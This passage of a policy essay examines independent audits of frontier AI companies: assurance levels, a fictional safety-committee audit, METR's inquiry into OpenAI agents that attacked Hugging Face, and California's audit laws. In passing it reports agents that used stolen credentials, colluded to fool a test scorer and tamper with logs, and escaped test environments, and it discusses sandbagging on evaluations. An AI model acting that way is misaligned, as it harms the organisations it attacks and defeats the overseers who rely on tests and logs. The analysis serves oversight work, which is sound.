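For governance, the proposal lists board minutes, approval emails, incident reports, decision logs and messages in which staff raised concerns with their managers. Auditors could also interview directors, executives and the people who run particular processes, sit in on meetings, and follow one decision from start to finish. This material helps them judge how far to trust the rest of the evidence. A risk assessment is less reliable, for example, if its author had to finish it by launch day and knew which conclusion management wanted. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor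 should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had security failures. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran an app with a flaw that silently switched off the login check, which left the app open to the internet for several days (METR, 2026). An attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR also found that some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle, though it believes attackers did not reach it.

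Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops that it supplies, and that only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material. These precautions are sensible, but they make the auditor depend on the company's equipment. The proposal therefore also includes test environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests.

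### The four levels

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, for a few weeks or months. An organisation chart and signed statements from managers | Nearly everything the company says | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
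| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of the main systems, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across departments, over several months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The company's test results held up when the auditor repeated them, and this release went through the required approval |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data, staff and safety discussions, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
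| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to evade them |

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Audits at AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties expect cheating, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

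Audit conclusions have no fixed expiry date at any level. Brundage and colleagues say only that AAL-1 conclusions go out of date quickly. At AAL-2, auditors compare statistical fingerprints of outputs to check that the model in use is still the one they audited. The conclusions then hold until something important changes, but researchers know little about whether fingerprints can detect a new filter or new standing instructions to the model. At AAL-3, certificates would lapse automatically after a major change, and at AAL-4, auditors should notice a breach before it does significant harm.

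The very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The proposal's summary calls both AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, but the main text calls only AAL-4 infeasible and describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult. It gives early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3, and late 2027 for AAL-4, if serious investment begins soon.

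To rule out deception, an auditor has to show that no important evidence is missing. This is hard because an employee can carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Speed is another obstacle, since someone can switch off a safeguard in seconds. So is confidentiality, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Researchers have tested models in secure hardware that keeps both sides' secrets, but only small models that were not in commercial use.

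Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. Even the best audits in the near future would therefore assume that the company is basically honest, much as PIP's certifier did.

### Can the safety committee stop a release?

Suppose an invented developer, Marlow, says that its safety committee can stop any release. The table shows what an auditor might accept as evidence.

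| Evidence | Enough at AAL-1 | Needed at AAL-2 | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The text gives the committee a veto | Nobody can overrule the veto without leaving a record | Whether an exception for "urgent" releases is too wide |
| Minutes | A manager states that the committee meets | Minutes for every release in the past year | Whether the members asked serious questions |
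| A past delay | An example from the company | Plans and emails from before and after the decision | Whether the committee caused the delay |
| Interviews | The chair explains the procedure | Private interviews with testers, product managers and committee members | Whom to believe when they disagree |
| Test results | The summary that the committee received | The summary compared with the original logs | Whether an omission mattered |

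At AAL-1, the auditor could report that the charter gives the committee a veto and that they found nothing to contradict this in a few weeks of work. The auditor could not say whether the veto works in practice.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets the minutes for all 12 of Marlow's releases that year. The committee approved 11 and delayed one, in May, by two weeks. The delay is weak evidence of a working veto if the product wasn't ready anyway, so the auditor also reads the project plan and finds that the committee made the company miss a release date the sales team had already announced.

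The auditor then interviews six employees separately, with no manager or company lawyer in the room. Five say that the committee is independent. The sixth, a tester, says that her colleagues stopped raising problems after the chief executive complained about the May delay. She may have a grievance, or be the only one willing to say so. If records show that staff sent the committee nine concerns per month before May and two per month afterwards, her account becomes more believable, although the number could also have fallen because the models became safer.

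The most revealing check compares what the committee was shown with the logs. For a release in September, the committee saw a slide saying that the model had given useful help with 20 of 500 dangerous requests, or 4%. The logs contain a second test, in which the testers tried each request up to ten times and got useful help at least once with 135 of them, or 27%. Both figures are correct, but a criminal can also try ten times, so the committee probably needed the 27%. The auditor has to decide whether leaving it out was a reasonable simplification or a serious failure, and no rule can fully settle that.

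Checking logs is slow, so the auditor may check them for only four of the 12 releases. If September's summary was the only misleading one, a random sample of four has a one-in-three chance of including it. If two summaries were misleading, the chance of including at least one is 58%. The auditor also can't sample a model that Marlow uses internally and never sent to the committee.

A fair AAL-2 conclusion would be that the committee had a real veto and used it once, but did not receive an important test result for one of the four releases the auditor checked. The public would learn more from this than from a pass or fail. But it wouldn't show that the committee prevents harm, since the evidence on boards and safety reviews in hospitals and banks is mixed.

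### Has anyone done this?

Brundage and colleagues write that they know of no established precedents for assessing AI companies' risk culture or internal processes. This is slightly overstated for processes, because certifiers had already audited AI management at Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business against ISO/IEC 42001. But the public cannot tell from those certificates whether managers listened to bad news.

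METR had come closer by reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's reviewers read the full text and could say whether the cuts in the public version were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. But most of the evidence was about the models.

No independent audit of a frontier developer's risk culture appears to have been published in 2026 either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, but these were cases of AI agents misbehaving. METR now wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers work out how training and working conditions led to the worst ones. Such investigations would reveal more about the decisions of the people in charge.

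### Six days at OpenAI

The best public example of deep access is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because of gaps in the data behind earlier drafts.

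About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, far too many for the investigators to read. Three people splitting the messages and working eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds for each, with no time left for the agents' other records. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which used roughly $400,000 of credits, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At list prices, the computing for this one investigation cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

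OpenAI supplied the AI model that did the analysis, along with free credits. A version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no straightforward lying by the model, but could not rule it out. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The AI analysis failed to make clear that this was deceptive, which a human reader would probably have noticed, and a second AI analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

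The investigators also could not question the prototype that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. These measures may have been sensible for security, but they ruled out the obvious experiment of running the model again under slightly different conditions.

OpenAI also influenced the inquiry's scope. Greenblatt (2026) writes that OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July, although the web version of the report (Redwood Research, 2026) gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained that the investigators had a fixed list of seven questions, none of which asked whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Another objected that nobody should call the investigation independent,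 because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time.

The second reader has a point about future access. On redactions, though, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so. The investigators had seen the original material and made that statement under their own names, which makes it more credible than a company's assurance about its own cuts. The report was also much better than having only OpenAI's account. But OpenAI could change the terms of the investigation, and the investigation would not meet the AAL-3 standard, which requires someone other than the company to pay and gives auditors the authority to examine anything.

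An audit contract could guarantee access to the model under investigation and let auditors follow a lead beyond the original dates, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. It could also pay for enough people to check a random sample of the AI's analysis by hand.

### What model tests can add

Governance records show what people decided, and model tests can show whether they had the facts. An auditor can repeat the tests that a safety committee relied on or try to get past a safeguard that it thought was strong. If the results differ from what the committee believed, the auditor can then examine how it reached that view.

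Tests are much worse at proving that a model is safe, because the model may behave worse than anything testers find. Results also depend on how requests are worded. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after small changes in syntax. A model that passes a fixed list of questions may therefore fail when the same questions are reworded.

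A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It could instead deliberately perform badly to avoid triggering a safety limit, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose Marlow requires extra security for any model that can plan a cyberattack. If a model with this skill deliberately failed the test, Marlow would sell it without the extra security, and an auditor reading the committee's minutes would find nothing wrong.

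Brundage and colleagues suggest making tests resemble real use, reading the model's intermediate reasoning, studying its inner workings and testing versions without safeguards. Auditors should also keep their test questions private and include marker text that would later reveal whether the developer had trained a model on them. These methods make sandbagging harder but can't rule it out, because a model that hides a skill well enough produces the same results as a model without it.

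In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. According to Greenblatt, the OpenAI agents worked together for days in July to trick the program that scored their test, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely to hide from people. But logs exposed the misleading slide at Marlow, so an auditor now has to ask whether a model could have altered the company's records, as well as whether the managers did. Developers can address this without waiting for AAL-4 by keeping a copy of the logs where no agent can change it.

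#### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl's statistical certification is an alternative for systems with a clear definition of failure. Its main attraction for governance is that a public authority, not the developer, sets the limit that testers measure against. Anyone who repeats the test can confirm or overturn the certificate.

Levy and Perl demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system, for which engineers can define failure. It's much harder to define the range of requests a general-purpose model should handle. The method leaves out deliberate attacks, so it can't cover misuse, and it wouldn't show whether the safety committee can stop a release. But a frontier audit could use the same division of work, in which a public body sets the unacceptable level of risk and auditors check whether the developer's decisions keep risk below it.

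### Objections and replies

Because AI audits go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues propose different schedules for different parts of the company. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major events such as a new release or a serious incident when they happen, and use software to watch for changes in the models' behaviour. This is a reasonable plan for governance, which changes fairly slowly, but nobody has agreed how large a change in a model should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will be reviewing constantly, and if it is too high, a certificate will stay in force after the model has changed substantially.

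Another objection is that companies will aim for the criteria and neglect safety. Suppose a model has 80 points for reasoning and 40 for safety. A benchmark that weights reasoning at three quarters and safety at one quarter gives it 70, while users who care equally about both would give it 60. If the developer moves ten points from safety to reasoning, the benchmark score rises to 75, but the users' score stays at 60.

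*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI providers learn what raises benchmark scores and invest accordingly. Keeping the questions and their weights secret narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. This suggests that secrecy helps but is not a complete solution. The simulation rests on many simplified assumptions, however, and Dave and colleagues offer it only as a source of hypotheses.

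Governance criteria are probably even easier to game than benchmarks. If a certificate required a safety committee to have delayed at least one release in the past year, committees would soon delay a release by a day to meet the requirement. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an audit's goals stable but letting auditors choose and change their methods. They admit that companies could use this flexibility to look for a lenient auditor. Having an outside body assign the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove much of that risk.

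A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI, and that METR has between 21 and 50 staff. They want lead auditors to hire specialists for each subject, and universities to supply researchers who could do audits part-time after some training. Both ideas would help regardless of who authorises the auditors.

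Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. The market is also very small. There are not many more than five frontier developers, and a specialist firm with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is a warning sign.

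The most serious objection is that an audit may reassure people when it shouldn't. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. The public thinks an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable confidence in the accounts. Arthur Andersen's approval of Enron's accounts did not protect investors. Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting.

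Brundage and colleagues reply that every audit report should state its level, what it left out and what would make its conclusions lapse. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. That would help careful readers, but a headline is likely to be only that the company "passed an audit". The risk of misleading people is greatest at AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues concede would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries, so it would be safer to call it a review.

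## California's audit laws and the proposed national standards body

In most of the United States, anyone can sell an AI audit, whatever they know about AI. California is the first state to regulate who may sell them, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate expert auditors, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. Neither law requires developers to get an audit or gives anyone the power to block a model.

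In November, a report that Newsom ordered recommended compulsory outside checks. The federal government has a voluntary agreement with six companies, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body.

### What the two laws do

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. This resembles accreditation, because the state recognises the auditors and leaves them to judge developers.

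The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or run AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, credits the law with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations" but also calls the framework voluntary. The second description is more accurate, because the law creates a list of organisations that could do such evaluations if a developer asked them to.

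AB 1405 makes registration compulsory only for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 used the same term for an audit of the AI system itself, to check whether it met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security (version history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

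California's main law on frontier developers, SB 53 of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An audit of whether a developer's safety committee works as the developer promised in its framework would probably be a covered audit. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons might not be, so a company that sells only such tests may not have to register.

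The state also dropped a plan to write the standards itself. A mid-2026 draft would have had a new state commission publish minimum standards, based on what the law requires, and advanced standards, based on emerging best practice, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the enacted law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. Two IVOs could therefore test the same model in different ways, reach different conclusions and both keep their designation.

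### Independence rules and the audit report

AB 1405 contains most of the independence rules. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor:

- may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement
- may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, built or ran
- may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit
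- must assign a team that together has the skills the audit needs

Individual auditors also can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that ban. An auditor can therefore give a developer a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. This matters because developers can pay auditors far more than a non-profit can.

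Reasonable pay from the company under audit does not count as a conflict of interest. SB 813 adds that an IVO must charge market rates and that its fee may not depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The Gujarat experiment removed that weakness by assigning auditors at random.

The audit report must contain:

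- the scope, objectives and results, with the evidence for the results
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company has adopted and followed its own safety rules, so far as the audit covers them
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in access or evidence
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law

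The fourth item is the most useful because it requires an auditor who was refused the board minutes to record that they were missing. A developer then can't describe a partial review as complete without contradicting its auditor's report.

But the auditor gives the report only to the developer. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so the public may never learn about the gap. An IVO has to report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any developer. The whistleblower clause protects an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor is breaking the law, but does not mention reports about the developer.

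Certifiers that work internationally may have trouble following both AB 1405, which expects them to suggest remedies where appropriate, and ISO/IEC 42006, which bars them from recommending specific solutions to a client. A certifier could probably satisfy both by describing what a repair must achieve and leaving the design to the developer. Licensed accountants can avoid part of the problem, because they count as meeting AB 1405's rules on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's rules.

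Registering takes little more than paperwork. The auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications, describes itself in up to 500 words and supplies its operating procedure, including the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The law doesn't require the agency to test whether those claims are true. If someone complains, the agency may investigate. It can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general, but only after giving the auditor a chance to fix the violation or contest the removal. The registry must also include a statement that registration is not an endorsement, though some customers will surely treat it as one.

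### The liability shield

SB 813 originally offered strong legal protection to developers who volunteered for certification. Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's patient records, and the hospital sues the developer. Under the first AI version of the bill, the developer could have used a certificate that was valid at the time of the injury as an affirmative defence to escape liability. A later version created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the hospital proved otherwise.

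The next major rewrite dropped the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer can show the court its audit, but the hospital can argue that it was superficial. If the audit report listed a fault that the developer never repaired, the report may help the hospital more than the developer.

A law firm writing on Mondaq concludes that an audit may reduce a company's liability, though it says the exact meaning of the relevant wording is unclear. California's legislators were right to drop stronger versions of this protection. The breast implant maker PIP held a valid certificate during its fraud, and if that certificate had protected it from lawsuits, injured people would have found it even harder to challenge a careless inspection. But without such protection, developers have much less reason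 to volunteer for an audit. Those that expect a bad result have the least reason, so the volunteers will probably be skewed heavily towards developers that expect to do well.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved some of their deadlines earlier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and to open the registry by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The order does not change when registration becomes compulsory, so unregistered auditors will still be able to work legally for 13 months after the registry opens.

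The order also asked for advice on stricter measures, including placing IVOs inside developers' offices, verifying the safety frameworks that developers must publish, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He changed his position after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

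The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. The table compares the September laws with the report's recommendations, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

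| | September laws | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | Yes, throughout training, development and release |
| Who sets the standard? | Each IVO proposes its own methods | The state sets a baseline, and IVOs turn it into tests |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The state should consider assigning one |
| Who sees the findings? | The developer | State regulators, without redactions |
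| Who can stop a model? | Nobody outside the company | State officials, in an emergency |

Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. This power is for stopping a model that is already dangerous, whereas an aircraft's type certificate is an approval before release. None of the recommendations that the governor's office lists would require approval before release for every model.

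The panel also wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. That would help officials warn other potential victims, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice sooner that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Assigning auditors to developers, instead of letting developers choose them, would be the most important change to auditors' incentives. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they keep getting work. People in the business rarely say this in public, and METR has more access to frontier developers than almost anyone else. But the panel only asks the state to consider assignment.

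None of this is law, and the legislature has to approve it. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Accounts differ on who would have to comply. The governor's office refers to baseline standards for all AI companies, while UA.News, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, refers only to major developers of advanced models.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits from 2028. Developers may therefore have to undergo an audit there before California's legislature decides whether to require one.

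### What FINRA does

Frontier developers sell their models in every state, so many would prefer a single national standard. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a federal regulator patterned on aviation's. A month later, Hassabis proposed a body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for about 3,000 firms, examines brokers, inspects firms' records and can fine or expel members. The firms fund it through fees. It differs from an ordinary trade association in two ways. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against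 its penalties.

FINRA's record is mixed. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud from at least five sources, years before it collapsed. FINRA did not act, partly because its staff doubted that the investments Stanford was selling fell within its jurisdiction. A body for AI could fail to act for the same reason when the risk comes from unreleased models, such as the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

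The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work at another financial firm within a year. The study can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because FINRA oversees every broker. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, whereas INPO does not publish its ratings of nuclear plants.

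FINRA is also a poor guide to who should be able to block a release. It mostly licenses and disciplines people and firms, and does not approve each investment before they sell it. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' advice to certify processes instead of models. Legislators who want a veto over dangerous models will have to add one.

They will also have to decide how to supervise it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise on its own. A private AI body with a legal power to block models would probably need similar review, and would then lose some of the speed that makes a private body attractive.

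### The companies' own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without the government, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report in The Information. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but has not verified it. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create it did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

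The proposed national standards body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

The table compares the three plans and the White House accord. The entries for Amodei and Hassabis follow the industries they used as models for their proposals.

| | Amodei's regulator | Hassabis's body | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House accord |
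|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | A federal agency | The body, with a federal agency approving its rules | The companies' own body | Each company |
| Who tests? | The developer, with the agency checking | The developer, with the body checking | Auditors that the authority certifies | An external auditor |
| Who pays? | Developers pay for tests, taxpayers for the agency | The industry | Presumably the member companies | Each company |
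| Who can block a release? | The agency | The body or its supervisor, if the law gives them that power | No known power | Nobody outside the company |

The companies cite FINRA as their model, but under the plan no law would require developers to join, and no agency would approve the rules or hear appeals. FINRA gets its power from both of these features. A company that the authority expelled could keep selling its models. In these respects the plan is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

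Competition law may weaken the authority further. If three rivals agree to delay each other's products, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Government supervision gives FINRA some protection against such claims. Without that supervision, the authority's lawyers may advise it to publish guidance and leave every release decision to the company.

The new authority's small membership would be another problem. None of FINRA's thousands of members can threaten its budget by leaving. But if three companies funded the authority equally, each would provide a third of its budget and could threaten to withdraw that money over a ruling it disliked.

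The authority would also accredit the auditors who check its own member companies. California plans to designate auditors too, so an auditor could have approval from the authority, the state, or both. Buyers should trust the state's approval more, at least until the authority shows that it will remove an auditor for being too lenient.

It is unclear whether the authority exists yet. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator claimed it had launched in October, but no more reliable source is known to have confirmed this, and the claim may be a garbled version of the original report.

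### The White House accord

In late September 2026 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal controls. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published a statement with deadlines, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026):

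- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor to check the security of its models.
- By the same date, the companies are to announce a timetable for technical controls that stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.

The accord also provides for board committees, which were reportedly due to meet by 31 January too, although Sputnik gave that date only for the standards.

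The auditor is due a month before the standards, so at first it may have nothing agreed to audit against. It could use the time to learn how the company works. But if the company takes the auditor's advice on its standards, the auditor will be judging rules it helped to write.

A signatory that misses a deadline faces no known penalty. The administration could criticise it in public or give government contracts to its competitors, but companies can leave the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that deceives its customers. A false claim to have had an independent audit might count as deception, though nobody has tested this on the accord.

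OpenAI has given an early indication of what signatories may count as compliance. In November it announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would become "embedded assessors". OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Apollo will investigate whether some models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

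This work is valuable, and Apollo will see some models that OpenAI has not released. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

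OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The first point is true, and it is a good reason to write standards. Until they exist, a tester who thinks managers are ignoring her has to let those managers know before she can properly explain why.

Goodfire will help OpenAI debug models during training. It will also publish its findings, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, which sounds more like consulting than auditing. Under AB 1405, Goodfire probably could not later conduct a covered audit of anything it had materially helped to develop.

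### Speed and expertise

The best argument for an industry body is that governments are slow. The FAA took 14 years to turn an advisory group's proposal on hidden failures into a rule. Even after Newsom's order, California will not have criteria for IVOs until May 2027. If three companies agreed on a test for cyberattack skills, they could start using it within a month.

The AI companies also employ many of the people who know how to design such a test. Regulators in aviation and medicine rely on industry experts too, and the legislators who wrote SB 813 accepted this reliance. The agency has to consider existing standards, including those from AI companies, and its working groups must include engineers from competing developers as well as AI safety experts. California could therefore include a good standard from the companies' authority in its criteria without giving the authority any legal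 power.

This route also carries a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Companies have more engineers to send to meetings than anyone else, and the same experts often advise governments and work for developers. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar welcomed California's November report in his role as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He and 12 others also wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53. This isn't improper, since both roles are public, but independent advice will be hard for a state to find.

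People also disagree about what independence means. Some critics think evaluators depend too much on developers. Others attack them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Assigning auditors would answer the first complaint but not the second. Publishing the evidence would help with both, because people who distrust an auditor could check its reasoning.

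The Federation of American Scientists proposes, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), that a central organisation accredit and fund evaluators so that they don't depend on developers' money. Its reason is that safety claims now depend on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. The proposed system would be close to what worked in Gujarat if the clearinghouse also repeated some of the tests. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised the idea that AI companies can police themselves, according to Stan.

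### Small developers and open models

Audits take up a larger share of a small company's budget. The cheapest of the proposed AI Assurance Levels might cost up to $600,000, which is 10% of a developer's annual budget of $6 million but 0.01% of a budget of $6 billion. Large companies can therefore support strict rules partly to keep competitors out.

Lawmakers can mostly solve this by exempting small firms. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and audit requirements could use the same threshold. A small company could then one day train a dangerous model without being audited, but few can afford the computing power now.

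When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't get them back. The developer could stop training a new version but could not shut down every copy. California's proposed requirement that developers of large systems demonstrate an emergency shutdown could therefore amount to a ban on releasing the largest models openly, unless the state makes an exception.

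Supporters of open models would object that these models are easier to audit than closed ones, because outsiders can study them without asking permission. That is an advantage before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't help an official stop an attack already under way. A sensible rule would require more evidence of safety before an open release, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic should not be the only ones to decide how much more evidence is needed, because they make most of their AI revenue from models they keep on their own servers.

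### Private rules and public law

An industry body can also weaken the case for legislation, because legislators who hear that companies have hired auditors and agreed on standards may decide to wait. This could happen even if the companies don't intend it. The 2026 plans don't prove that they do, since the companies reportedly asked for federal oversight first and turned to self-regulation after the administration failed to agree on it.

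Public law gives courts powers that the authority lacks. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the same week that the company announced its assessors. He described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case will take time, and the court may reject his account, but it can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that the company's embedded assessors are not allowed to read.

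The two approaches can also support each other, as INPO and the nuclear regulator did. The companies' authority could write detailed tests quickly, while a public agency chose the auditors, received their full reports and had the power to stop a model. Congress or the states could set this up after the authority launches, but by then the companies will have written the rules and picked the first auditors, and both will be harder to replace.
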